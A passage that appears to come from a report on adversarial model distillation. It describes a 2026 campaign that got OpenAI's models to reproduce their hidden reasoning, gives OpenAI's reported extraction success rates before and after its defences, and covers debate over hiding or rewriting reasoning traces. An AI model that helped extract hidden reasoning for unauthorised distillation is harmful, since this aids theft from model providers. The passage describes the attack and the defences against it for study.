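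OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, that got OpenAI's models to reproduce their hidden reasoning without breaking any encryption. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, sets out the company's defences. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports the main result: in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's figure, which is an estimate of how much real collectors took. They come from OpenAI's own testers, who may not have tried everything a determined collector would.

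Providers could also show customers an altered version of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues propose having a second model rewrite it to make it less useful for training a student model.

O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for it and need it to notice when an automated task is going wrong. Hiding it also makes inheritance harder for outsiders to detect, because they need to see how Claude reasons to check whether Kimi reasons the same way.
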